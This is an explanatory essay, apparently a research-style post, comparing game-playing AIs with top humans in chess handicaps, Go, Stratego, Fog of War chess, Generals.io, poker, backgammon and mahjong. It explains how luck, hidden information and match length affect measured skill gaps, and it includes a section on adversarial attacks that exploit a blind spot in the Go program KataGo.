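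The assumption about the opponent has to be roughly right, though. Leela is set up to face someone good enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose, so Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field (2321). No one has tested Stockfish and Leela against the same people under the same conditions, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from this way of playing.

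### Handicap stones in Go

The traditional handicap in Go lets the weaker player put extra stones on the board before the game begins. Among amateurs, one stone usually makes up for a difference of one rank. Go players commonly estimate that top professionals need two or three stones against the best programs.

Few public games have been played at these handicaps. In January 2018 the Tencent program Fine Art gave Ke Jie two stones and won. Lee Sedol played three games against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019, just after he retired. He received two stones in two of them, winning one and losing the other, and lost the third on even terms. Programs have improved since, so these results may understate the handicap a professional would need today.

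Two or three stones is a larger handicap than it may seem for programs that almost never lose an even game. A stone, like a knight in chess, is worth more to a stronger player, who wastes less of the advantage. A professional with a two-stone lead gives a program far fewer chances to catch up than an amateur would.

### What a handicap can measure

Handicap games show differences that games on equal terms can't, because a score of 70% has much more room to change than one of 99.7%. They also measure the advantage in pieces. Based on the Jerusalem results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess its engine would break even with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and about 2600 when it starts without a knight.

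Those numbers describe how people play under particular conditions and are weak evidence of how close the engine is to perfect play. A perfect opponent with an extra rook would win every time, so the games Leela wins at that handicap depend on human mistakes. The break-even point changes when people get more time or someone trains a better network. titotal found a report of a grandmaster who scored 80% with an extra knight against another engine, Komodo. That score is much higher than the Leela Chess Zero project would expect from a typical grandmaster against its current program.

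Even within chess, the amount of extra material doesn't predict the result well. By titotal's count, an extra rook is a 14% advantage and two extra bishops are an 18% advantage, but titotal won about 2% of games with the extra rook and half with the extra bishops. The games also give no way to convert a queen into an amount of money, manpower or computing power, and titotal says the experiment reveals very little about the question behind it, which was whether intelligence can overcome a lack of resources in a real conflict.

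### A superhuman program with a blind spot

A rating or a handicap also summarizes results against opponents who are trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from what worked. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

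The attacking program wins by steering the game into a rare kind of position in which KataGo wrongly evaluates a large group of its own stones as safe. The program isn't good at Go in general. Amateurs easily beat an early version of it, although KataGo would easily beat those amateurs. People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

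KataGo lost these games because it misjudged positions that its self-play had rarely produced, not because of chance or hidden information. It was therefore very exploitable, even though its average results against ordinary opponents were far better than any human's. The attacker had an unusual advantage, though, because it could practice without limit against an opponent that never changed.

Repairing the weakness proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defenses: extra training on the dangerous kind of position, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped already known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs, mostly with variations on the original trick.

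## Matches with hidden pieces or fog

A chess engine calculates from the actual position on the board. A Stratego program has the locations of the enemy pieces but not their identities, so it needs moves that work reasonably well in many possible positions. Neither Stratego nor Fog of War chess involves dice or cards, so matches in these two games are the best evidence of how hidden information alone affects a strong player's advantage.

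### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

Ataraxos has three neural networks. The first arranges its 40 pieces before the game, one square at a time. The second chooses moves and estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss from any position. The third predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces are.

The first two learned together as the program played 163 million games against itself, starting with no knowledge of strategy. After each batch, training raised the probability of arrangements and moves that had done better than expected. With hidden information, this process tends to cycle. If the program bluffs too often, it learns to call bluffs, then it learns to stop bluffing, and eventually bluffing works again. To dampen these cycles, Sokota and colleagues penalized predictable play, and they reduced both the penalty and the size of each adjustment as training went on. When they cut the penalty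 too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost most of its variety, stopped learning, and was often easy to exploit.

The guessing network was trained on games the finished program played against itself. The simulator tracks every piece, so each guess could be compared with the actual pieces.

To choose a move, Ataraxos runs 1,000 short simulations. If it has 25 legal moves, it draws about 40 arrangements of the enemy pieces from the guessing network, which produces likely arrangements more often. It tries each move in every arrangement, then the move network plays both sides for another 39 moves and estimates the result. Ataraxos averages the estimates for each legal move to give it a value between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.

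Ataraxos uses the moves' values to adjust the probabilities its network had already assigned, then picks a move at random using the new probabilities. If it always played the move with the highest value, an opponent could learn to predict it. When the network gave two moves of the same piece equal probability and their values differ by d, the settings from the match make the better move e^(d/0.022) times as likely as the other. A lead of 0.01 makes it about 1.6 times as likely, and a lead of 0.05 about ten times. The program therefore stays unpredictable when moves are close in value and rarely plays one that looks clearly worse.

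The simulations assume that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. The program learns nothing about the person it is facing and follows the same strategy in every game.

### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Each side had 15 minutes per game plus three free seconds per move. Sokota and colleagues paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

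Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, played Ataraxos in a match that lasted three weeks. The program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. He considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

Max Roelofs, who has finished second in the world championship three times, says that margins between top players are usually very small because everyone has to take risks. Ataraxos nevertheless scored 85% against Niemeijer, equivalent to an Elo gap of 301 points. Niemeijer won one game in twenty, fewer than Christiano's guess that a strong player could beat a perfect opponent 10 to 20% of the time, but that result is consistent with a true win rate as high as 25%.

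The four draws were partly due to Ataraxos's style. In the opening, it accepts a draw more readily than people do if attacking would, on average, lose more than it gains, as happened in the eleventh game. It also uses some bluffs that people consider far too risky, and it moves in ways that make its pieces hard to identify. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) cites Gabriele Farina, one of Ataraxos's developers, as saying that a person may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, but Ataraxos doesn't overreact and give away what else it is hiding.

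Players told the researchers that the program seems "preternaturally lucky", with the right pieces always in the right places. Since Stratego has no dice, much of this apparent luck must be good judgment about which gambles to take. An observer who can't see the probabilities behind a guess has trouble telling a skillful guess from a lucky one.

A few weeks later, Ataraxos played visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship in a demonstration. It won 38 games and lost 2, an effective win rate of 95% and a gap of 512 Elo points. The higher score would be expected against a mixed group, since few of the visitors would have been as strong as Niemeijer.

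### What changed after DeepNash

DeepMind had tried Stratego three years earlier with a program called DeepNash. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat and colleagues describe it as reaching "human expert level". DeepNash also learned through self-play, in a cycle described in Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*. It repeatedly solved an altered version of the game that discouraged it from straying too far from a reference strategy, then used the solution as the next reference. DeepNash did not use the usual kind of search because DeepMind (2022) considered it impractical for a game with so much hidden information.

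DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022. That 84% score corresponds to an advantage of 288 Elo points and is almost the same as Ataraxos's score against Niemeijer. But Sokota and colleagues give several reasons why the Gravon result made DeepNash look better than it was. Most players had already left the site, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people, and those who remained were far below the top level. They didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. They also didn't know that its strategy was fixed, so they couldn't tell that a trick that worked once was safe to repeat. And they may not have tried their hardest, since nobody had told them about the evaluation.

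At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, a score of 68%, which is equivalent to a 130-point Elo advantage. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

A rough comparison of the two championship demonstrations suggests that most of DeepNash's losses were probably due to weaknesses that a better program could avoid, rather than to bad luck. DeepNash lost 32% of its games in 2023, and Ataraxos lost 5% in 2025. The people who chose to play were not the same in both years, but a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

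The improvement didn't require more computing power. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training Ataraxos would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, which played over 30 times as many games against itself. They asked DeepMind for a direct match between the programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

### The same champion in a shorter game

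Barrage is a faster version of Stratego with 8 pieces per side instead of 40. Niemeijer is also ranked first in the world at Barrage, and Sokota and colleagues built a Barrage program with the same design as their Stratego program. We can therefore compare how the same champion does against the same kind of program in two related games.

The researchers arranged four series of 50 games against three two-time Barrage world champions. The guessing network wasn't ready when play began, so the program played the first three series without search.

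| Opponent | World rank | Search | Wins–losses–draws | Effective win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | no | 29–17–4 | 62% | 85 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | no | 36–12–2 | 74% | 182 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | no | 26–21–3 | 55% | 35 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | yes | 31–14–5 | 67% | 123 |

The program won every series, and its combined score of 64.5% leaves little doubt that it was better than these players. But with search in both games, its effective win rate against Niemeijer was 85% in the full game and only 67% in Barrage. Its Elo lead was 301 points in the full game and 123 in Barrage, and Niemeijer won 5% of the full games and 28% of the Barrage games.

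Barrage hides much less than the full game. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not which piece is which, and eight pieces can be assigned to their squares in at most 8! = 40,320 ways, compared with more than 10^33 in the full game. Ataraxos still did no better in Barrage, so more hidden information does not always mean a smaller edge.

A more likely explanation is that the full game gives the stronger player more chances to outplay the opponent. One wrong guess there may lose a player one piece out of 40, with plenty of time to recover, while a player with eight pieces may lose the game from one bad guess. A long game of Stratego is a little like a series of shorter ones, in which lucky and unlucky guesses partly cancel. Someone who wins 67% of games, with no draws, wins a best-of-nine match 86% of the time, which is about the same as Ataraxos's score in the full game.

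Other differences could account for part of the drop. The researchers trained the Barrage program separately, with less than half as much GPU time and a move network less than half the size, and its search looked 10 moves ahead instead of 40, so it may be weaker relative to the best humans. Games were also faster, with five minutes per side plus one free second per move. Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the version without search, which arranged its pieces the same way and had a similar style, so he knew more about his opponent in the second series. The samples are also small, and the 18-point drop is about two standard errors, so luck could explain it, although that isn't very likely.

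The benefit of search in Barrage is less certain. Niemeijer's two series differ by 12 points, only about 1.3 standard errors. Sokota and colleagues also chose him for the second series because he had lost the first by the smallest margin. If he had been a bit lucky in the first series, the program would probably have done better in the rematch even without search, but his experience from the first series should have helped him.

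### Chess in the fog

Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, has no network trained on Fog of War games and does all its reasoning during play. It keeps a list of every position that could be on the board, but the list is usually too long to analyze in depth, so it picks a few hundred positions at random.

These positions alone are not enough, because the opponent's next move depends on what the opponent thinks is possible. Suppose Obscuro has a hidden knight on one of two squares. The opponent doesn't know which, and may play a move that makes sense only if the knight is on the other square. Obscuro therefore has to analyze positions that it knows are not the real one. The opponent has to do the same for Obscuro, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that following this reasoning to the end can involve 10^18 positions. The equivalent number in two-player Texas hold'em is at most about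 1.6 million, which fits easily in a computer's memory.

Obscuro limits the chain of reasoning about what each player knows by dropping a position once its information implies that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This can occasionally remove an important position, but it usually works well in practice.

The program then builds a tree of possible continuations and repeats two steps until its time is up. It first computes near-equilibrium strategies for both sides within the tree, then extends the tree along lines that one side might want to try against the other's current strategy. Stockfish 14 evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches as if both players could see the whole board. Ordinary chess skill remains valuable in the fog, since Obscuro scored 82% against a version of itself with a crude evaluation based only on material and the number of visible squares.

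Zhang and Sandholm first tested Obscuro against people rated between 1450 and 2006 on Chess.com. They discarded 17 of the 117 games, for reasons such as lost connections and opponents who left early or lost on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 and lost 3. This result corresponds to an advantage of 604 Elo points, but is compatible with anything from about 410 to 880.

Against the top-ranked player, rated 2318, the program won 16 games and lost 4, which implies a gap of only 241 rating points. That match took two days, and the human could study the first ten games overnight. In both tests, each side had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Fast games probably help the program, as they did in the chess handicap matches, but people rarely play Fog of War chess at slower speeds, so there are no slow results for comparison.

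The top player won 20% of games, and the lower-rated players won 3%. This gap suggests that the top player won mostly through better play, even if some wins also needed a good guess, because luck alone would have given everyone roughly the same share of wins.

### Generals.io and other real-time games

In Generals.io, each player tries to find and capture the enemy's general, a base hidden in the fog. Armies grow over time, and faster for players who hold more territory, so an early mistake can decide the game. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops, so a sudden pause in the opponent's expansion may mean an attack is coming, even if no troops are in sight.

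Generals.io combines hidden information with chance, because each game starts on a random map. Mountains cover about a fifth of the squares, and the map includes 9 to 11 neutral castles that produce troops for whoever captures them. Each player always has a castle nearby, and the generals always start at least 17 steps apart, but the two starting positions are rarely equal. Both players also move at the same time, twice a second.

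Straka and colleagues trained their agent for seven days on four GPUs, then had it play on the public site for two months without further training. They later extended its record against the two highest-rated humans. The site's ratings are not Elo ratings, so the gaps in this table come only from the agent's win rates.

| Opponents | Games | Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 73.8% | 180 |
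| shimatetsu | 50 | 64.0% | 100 |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% | 144 |
| Humans rated 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% | 238 |
| Humans rated 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% | 291 |
| Humans rated below 80 | 346 | 88.4% | 353 |

The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom many players consider the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu. More surprisingly, humans rated below 80 won 40 of 346 games against it. If skill decided nearly everything, an agent that wins nearly three-quarters of its games against the best players should lose to weaker ones much less often.

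But some of those opponents were probably not weak. The site displays a cautious estimate of skill that starts low, rises as a player completes more games, and falls when they stop playing for a few days. A strong player who has a new account or is returning from a break can therefore have a low rating. Mithraaaa played the agent 249 times during the two months, using several accounts. The group rated 100 or more contains only 158 games, so at least 91 of Mithraaaa's games must count toward the lower groups.

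Among the opponents who played the agent at least ten times, two people and two bots were always rated below 80 when they played it. Together they won one game out of 50. The sample is small, but it suggests that the agent beats weak opponents much more reliably than the 88.4% figure implies. The agent may still lose some games because of random maps and simultaneous moves, but probably fewer than one in nine against players who really are weak.

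Generals.io is a much simpler relative of StarCraft II and Dota 2, the two real-time games that AI researchers studied most in the late 2010s. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, in 2019. It trained against other programs, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2 the same year, after training against current and past versions of itself.

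Both games hide part of the map, but they also reward fast and accurate control of many units, which is easier for a computer than for a person. Their results therefore reflect better execution as well as any advantage in strategy. The same concern applies to a lesser extent to Generals.io, where the agent takes only about 0.03 seconds on a laptop to choose a move, so it never misses a turn by being too slow.

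### How much hidden information takes away

Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, and Obscuro scored 80% against the leading Fog of War player. These scores are at least as high as those from the first victories over top players in chess and Go, where nothing is hidden. Deep Blue scored 58% in its winning match against Kasparov, and AlphaGo scored 80% against Lee Sedol. By its rating, Stockfish would score about 99.7% against the best human chess player ever, but chess engines have had almost thirty years to improve since Deep Blue. The gap of 15 to 20 percentage points between Stockfish and the two newer programs therefore can't be attributed to hidden information alone.

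The pools of human players also differ. Zhang and Sandholm counted about 19,000 active Fog of War players on Chess.com, far fewer than play ordinary chess. A commenter on sanxiyn's post doubts that the best Stratego players are near the limit of human ability. If that is right, chess champions are closer to that limit, and a program should dominate the smaller games more easily. The 80 and 85% scores might then be lower against a pool with more strong players, so hidden information may reduce a program's advantage more than those scores show.

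Hidden pieces don't prevent a strong agent from winning nearly every game against weak opponents. Ataraxos won 491 of 500 games against five older Stratego bots. If a coin flip had decided more than about 7% of those games, a score this high would have been unlikely. So luck that players can't influence has very little effect on who wins.

Randomization can still narrow the gap between two strong players, because each makes few mistakes for the other to exploit. Wins against weak bots can't measure this effect. The best evidence for it so far is the comparison with Barrage, where the same kind of program scored only 67% against the same champion. Barrage has far less hidden information, but players also have far less time to recover from a wrong guess.

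In the full game, Ataraxos scored 15 percentage points below perfect. Weaknesses in its play probably explain some of that gap. Sokota and colleagues note that its search can improve on the trained strategy by only one step per move, however much computing power it has, and they expect that networks with a better memory of earlier moves could play more strongly. The 15 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much Ataraxos lost to hidden information in that match than to an estimate of it, although twenty games are too few to fix the number precisely. Obscuro also has room to improve. It treats every position on its list as equally likely, even those that a sensible opponent would never have allowed, and it was still getting stronger with more thinking time in later tests.

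## Matches decided partly by cards and dice

Cards and dice add luck that no player can influence, whereas in Stratego and Fog of War chess all the uncertainty comes from the players. Programs have still surpassed the best humans at poker, backgammon and mahjong, but the result of a single hand or game is very weak evidence of who is better.

### How a poker program learns to bluff

Strong poker programs learn with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that every competitive Texas hold'em program of the previous six years had used some version of it.

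The program plays both sides of the game, starting with random moves. After each hand, it goes back over one side's decisions and works out what every available move would have won. From each of these amounts it subtracts the average for the mix of moves that side was using, and it adds the result, which may be negative, to a running total for that move. Game theorists call this total the move's regret. In the next hand, the program plays only moves with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret.

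Rock-Paper-Scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the opponent plays Paper, then Rock, then Scissors, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. The mixes and regrets below are in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors.

| Round | Program's mix | Other side plays | Average score of the mix | Regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Rock | −1 | 0, 2, 1 |
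| 3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | Scissors | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After the first round only Scissors has a positive regret, so the program plays Scissors in the second and loses to Rock. Rock would have scored 1 better by tying and Paper 2 better by winning, so their total regrets rise by 1 and 2. After the third round all the regrets are equal, and the program goes back to choosing evenly.

The mix can keep swinging like this for a long time, but its average over all rounds settles down. Suppose one side has won v per game on average, and neither side could have gained more than a small amount ε per game by playing any single strategy throughout. Then no strategy wins more than v + ε against the second side's average play, and the first side's average play wins at least v − ε against any strategy. The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so each average strategy is within 2ε of an equilibrium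 strategy, and ε shrinks with more practice.

A poker program keeps separate regrets for each combination of cards and betting that it distinguishes. "Counterfactual" refers to the what-if results, which the program can calculate because it has both sides' strategies. It learns to bluff without instruction. If the other side folds too often, betting with a weak hand wins more than giving up, so the regret for betting rises. The other side's regret for calling then rises, so it calls more often and bluffing wins less. On average, the two sides approach a rate of bluffing that neither can exploit.

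Two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes has fewer than 10^14 decision points, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015. When players can choose their bet sizes, there are more than 10^160, far too many to visit even once. Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm (2017), shrinks the game by considering only some bet sizes, and it may treat a bet of $101 as if it were $100. For its overall plan, it also sorts the 2.4 billion possible situations in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups and plays all the hands in a group alike.

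This plan is too crude for the later rounds, where small differences between hands matter, so from the third round on Libratus works out a more detailed strategy during play. It can't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game, because the opponent may have played the earlier rounds differently from what the plan assumes. The new strategy must keep the opponent from winning much more than the overall plan allowed, whatever cards the opponent has.

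A group led from the University of Alberta built DeepStack at about the same time. The program solves the current situation afresh at every decision instead of following an overall plan. It looks only a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate what each possible pair of private cards is worth. Moravčík and colleagues trained the network on 11 million random poker situations that they had already solved, at least approximately.

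### Two-player matches against professionals

As Moravčík and colleagues note, a program called Polaris beat a team of professionals at two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes in 2008. Programs took longer to beat professionals at the no-limit version, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of it against four professionals and lost by 0.091 big blinds per hand, nearly twice what professionals consider a sizable margin.

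In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands of poker against 33 professionals from 17 countries, whom the International Federation of Poker helped recruit. It won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than four standard errors above zero.

That margin probably overstates the program's lead over the best humans. The players were professionals, but not necessarily specialists in the two-player game. Only 11 of them finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack's estimated edge over those 11 was smaller, at 394. Only the top three finishers won prizes, so players who had fallen behind had a reason to gamble or quit. The strongest of the 11 lost by an estimated 70, which was not statistically significant.

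In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four of the top specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, who competed for a $200,000 prize pool. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and finished ahead of all four. The team reported a statistical significance of 99.98%, which implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

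The humans had some help. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Noam Brown recalls giving the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held that day, including the ones it had folded. They would normally have seen perhaps a third of those hands. Libratus also changed overnight. One part of the program noted bets by the humans that its plan did not include and worked out replies to them.

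Libratus often bet far more than the pot contained, sometimes its entire stack into a pot of $100 or $200. A human with the second-best possible hand then had to decide whether to risk everything on the chance that Libratus was bluffing. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. According to Brown, oversized bets have since become much more popular at high stakes, and professionals now train with programs. A rematch today might therefore be closer.

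The game was just as random when Libratus won, less than two years after Claudico lost, so better programming alone improved the result by 238 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The older programs had weaknesses that ordinary matches did not fully expose. When Moravčík and colleagues tested three programs from the annual computer poker competition against a simple method of finding counter-strategies, each lost more than 3,000 thousandths per hand, whereas folding every hand loses only 750. The same method failed to find a winning counter-strategy against DeepStack, although a better method might find one.

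### How many hands the edge needs

Multiplying Libratus's standard error of 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand by the square root of the 120,000 hands played gives a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand, nearly a hundred times the average win of 0.147. With these figures, the square-root formula gives the chance of being ahead after any number of hands.

That standard deviation may be too low for ordinary play. The organizers dealt mirrored cards to pairs of professionals, which removes some of the luck from the combined result. DeepStack's match did not use mirrored cards, and its published figures are consistent with a standard deviation of up to 26 big blinds. The table therefore shows Libratus's edge with both standard deviations, next to the edge of 50 that would please a professional.

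| Hands | Edge of 50, s.d. 14 big blinds | Edge of 147, s.d. 14 big blinds | Edge of 147, s.d. 26 big blinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 51% | 54% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 85% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 87% | more than 99.9% | 96% |

The single-hand figures mean little, because the results of one hand do not follow a normal curve. But even over 100 hands, which take several hours at a casino table, the best poker program of its day was only slightly more likely than a leading professional to finish ahead.

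In the real match, each professional played an average of 1,500 hands a day. Over that many hands, Libratus had a 59 to 66% chance of finishing ahead of its opponent, about the same edge as the Barrage program had over Niemeijer in a single game.

The formula also applies to Claudico's match. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, the standard error after 80,000 hands is about 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the loss of 91 thousandths was 1.8 standard errors. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance, even though four people had each played for dozens of hours.

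### Measuring skill with the luck taken out

The traditional way to reduce the luck of the deal is to play the same cards twice. Two programs can play a hand, swap seats and play it again, so that each gets the good cards once. A person would remember the cards, so a match against humans needs two people. Each plays the program separately, and one gets the cards that the program holds against the other.

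Bridge players have long compared their results on identical deals. In 2022 the French company NukkAI used this method to test its program NooK against eight world champions. Both sides played the same 800 deals against the same computer opponents, and NooK did better in 67 of the 80 sets of ten deals, or 84%. The test covered only the part of bridge in which the player who won the bidding tries to take a set number of tricks, so NooK did not have to bid or defend.

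Duplicate deals still leave some luck. If a program bluffs with a certain hand one time in five, the result depends on whether it happens to bluff this time. Burch and colleagues developed AIVAT to remove this kind of luck as well.

AIVAT starts with an estimate of how much each situation is worth. Suppose that before the last shared card, the program's position is worth 200 chips on average over all the cards that could come. The actual card raises the value to 900. AIVAT subtracts the difference of 700 from whatever the program goes on to win. If a bad card had lowered the value to −300, AIVAT would have added 500. In symbols, the correction for each card is

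average value over all possible cards − value after the actual card.

The corrections for all possible cards, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, so they don't favor either side in the long run, even if the value estimates are wrong. Bad estimates only make the method less effective at removing luck.

Researchers know how likely their own program is to choose each move, so they can correct for those choices in the same way. They can also average the result over all the cards the program might have held when it made the same bets, instead of using only its actual cards. This works because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones it held.

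Burch and colleagues tried these corrections on a million hands between two copies of a simple program.

| Corrections | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 big blinds | 100% |
| Cards dealt | 10.6 | 67% |
| Cards dealt, averaged over the program's possible hands | 8.0 | 38% |
| Full AIVAT, including the program's random choices | 4.0 | 10% |

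Correcting for the cards alone helps surprisingly little here, partly because the value estimates in this test did not distinguish between most hands. Using DeepStack's own estimates, which were much better, cut the standard deviation by 85%, so a match of 3,000 hands gives as much precision as an uncorrected match of about 130,000. The cards and DeepStack's own random choices accounted for about 98% of the variance in its results.

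After AIVAT corrected for luck, DeepStack's edge was 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand instead of 492, so it had been slightly lucky. The estimate was now more than 20 standard errors above zero, up from 4. AIVAT gives researchers a more precise estimate but doesn't change who wins the chips, so it wouldn't help a program that needed to come out ahead in a particular session.

### Six players at the table

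*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists the six-player program Pluribus among AIVAT's landmark applications. Pluribus needed AIVAT more than DeepStack did because it had a smaller edge and played far fewer hands than Libratus.

Pluribus's opponents were thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five of them at a time. After the AIVAT correction for luck, it won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Facebook, which helped develop the program, calculated that if each chip were worth a dollar, Pluribus would win about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour.

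The estimate is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97. This is much weaker evidence than there is for Libratus. If AIVAT reduced the standard deviation as much as it did in the two-player game, the standard error without it would have been between 80 and 170, too large for the match to be a useful test.

A second experiment supports the result. Darren Elias, who holds the record for World Poker Tour titles, and Chris Ferguson, who has won six World Series of Poker events, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Across all 10,000 hands, they lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

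Pluribus and Libratus had similar edges relative to the forced bets, although Pluribus's win rate looks much lower, as Scientific American noted at the time. Forced bets come around less often with six players, so someone who folds every hand loses an average of 250 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 in the two-player game. Each program's edge was just under 20% of the loss from folding in its own game.

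The guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy holds only for two players, so theory is less useful with six. Brown and Sandholm illustrate one reason with several lemonade sellers around a circular lake, each of whom wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each seller picks a different arrangement and takes their own place in it, the resulting positions will probably be uneven, with some sellers too close together.

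Other players' mistakes can also affect a result. A bad player who keeps losing chips to the same neighbor can make that neighbor look better than a stronger player across the table. Pluribus still won with a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents. Computing its overall plan would have cost about $144 in rented computer time. So a program can do well in practice without a guarantee, at least in six-player poker.

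### Backgammon and the length of a match

Backgammon, where only the dice are unpredictable, was one of the first games in which a program reached the level of the best humans by playing against itself. Gerald Tesauro developed the program, TD-Gammon, at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position. After every move, training shifted the estimate for the previous position toward the estimate for the new position, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. The dice kept leading the program into new positions, so it explored the game without deliberately choosing bad moves.

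An early version of TD-Gammon lost by 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A version with more training lost by one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. In 1998, TD-Gammon lost by 8 points over 100 games against Malcolm Davis, another of the world's best players.

These scores can't show who was better. Players can double the stakes during a game, and some wins count double or triple. Assuming a standard deviation of 3 points per game, a reasonable round figure, the total over 40 games has a standard deviation of about 19 points. A one-point loss is therefore compatible with a clear advantage for either side.

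Backgammon players now compare error rates. A program estimates how many points each possible move is worth on average, and the error is the difference in value between the best move and the one the player chose. The best humans lose roughly 0.006 points per decision. Current programs lose less, but how much less is hard to measure because programs also produce the estimates used to calculate the errors.

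At this error rate, a top human who makes 25 decisions in a game loses roughly 0.15 points per game on average to a perfect player. If the standard deviation is again 3 points, the perfect player is ahead after one game 52% of the time, after 100 games 69% of the time and after 1,000 games 94% of the time. Against a casual player who loses five times as much per decision, the perfect player is ahead 60% of the time after one game and 99% of the time after 100. Since the dice are the same in both cases, the edge over the best humans is small mainly because they play backgammon so well that there is little left to gain.

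The First Internet Backgammon Server, known as FIBS, has a rating formula that takes the length of the match into account. If one player is rated D points higher, that player's chance of winning a match to N points is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000)).

The FIBS backgammon rating formula is the Elo formula with a rating gap of D√N/5, where D is the difference between the players' FIBS ratings and N is the match length in points. A lead of 200 FIBS points is therefore equivalent to 40 Elo points in a one-point match and 200 in a 25-point match.

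| Match length | Chance for a player rated 200 points higher | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% | 40 |
| 5 points | 63% | 89 |
| 9 points | 67% | 120 |
| 25 points | 76% | 200 |

The √N comes from the same reasoning as the square-root formula for a series of games. If every game counted for one point, a 25-point match would be a best-of-49 series, and a player who wins 55.7% of games would win it 79% of the time. The FIBS figure of 76% is a little lower, as expected, because games worth several points shorten the match. FIBS assumes its formula rather than deriving it from measured results. Under that assumption, the 200-point favorite would need a match to about 400 points to have a 99% chance of winning.

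### Mahjong, Scrabble and dou dizhu

Mahjong has four players, hidden tiles and a random draw every turn. In 2019 Microsoft's program Suphx played 5,760 games on the Japanese site Tenhou and earned a higher long-run rating than the site's top human players. It came first in about 29% of its games and last in about 19%, whereas equally skilled players would finish in each place 25% of the time. The difference is far too large to be luck over so many games, but someone watching a single game would have had trouble telling which player was superhuman. Suphx was better at avoiding last place than at coming first, which suits Tenhou's rating system because last place carries a heavy penalty. Tencent's LuckyJ later earned a higher rating than Suphx on the same site.

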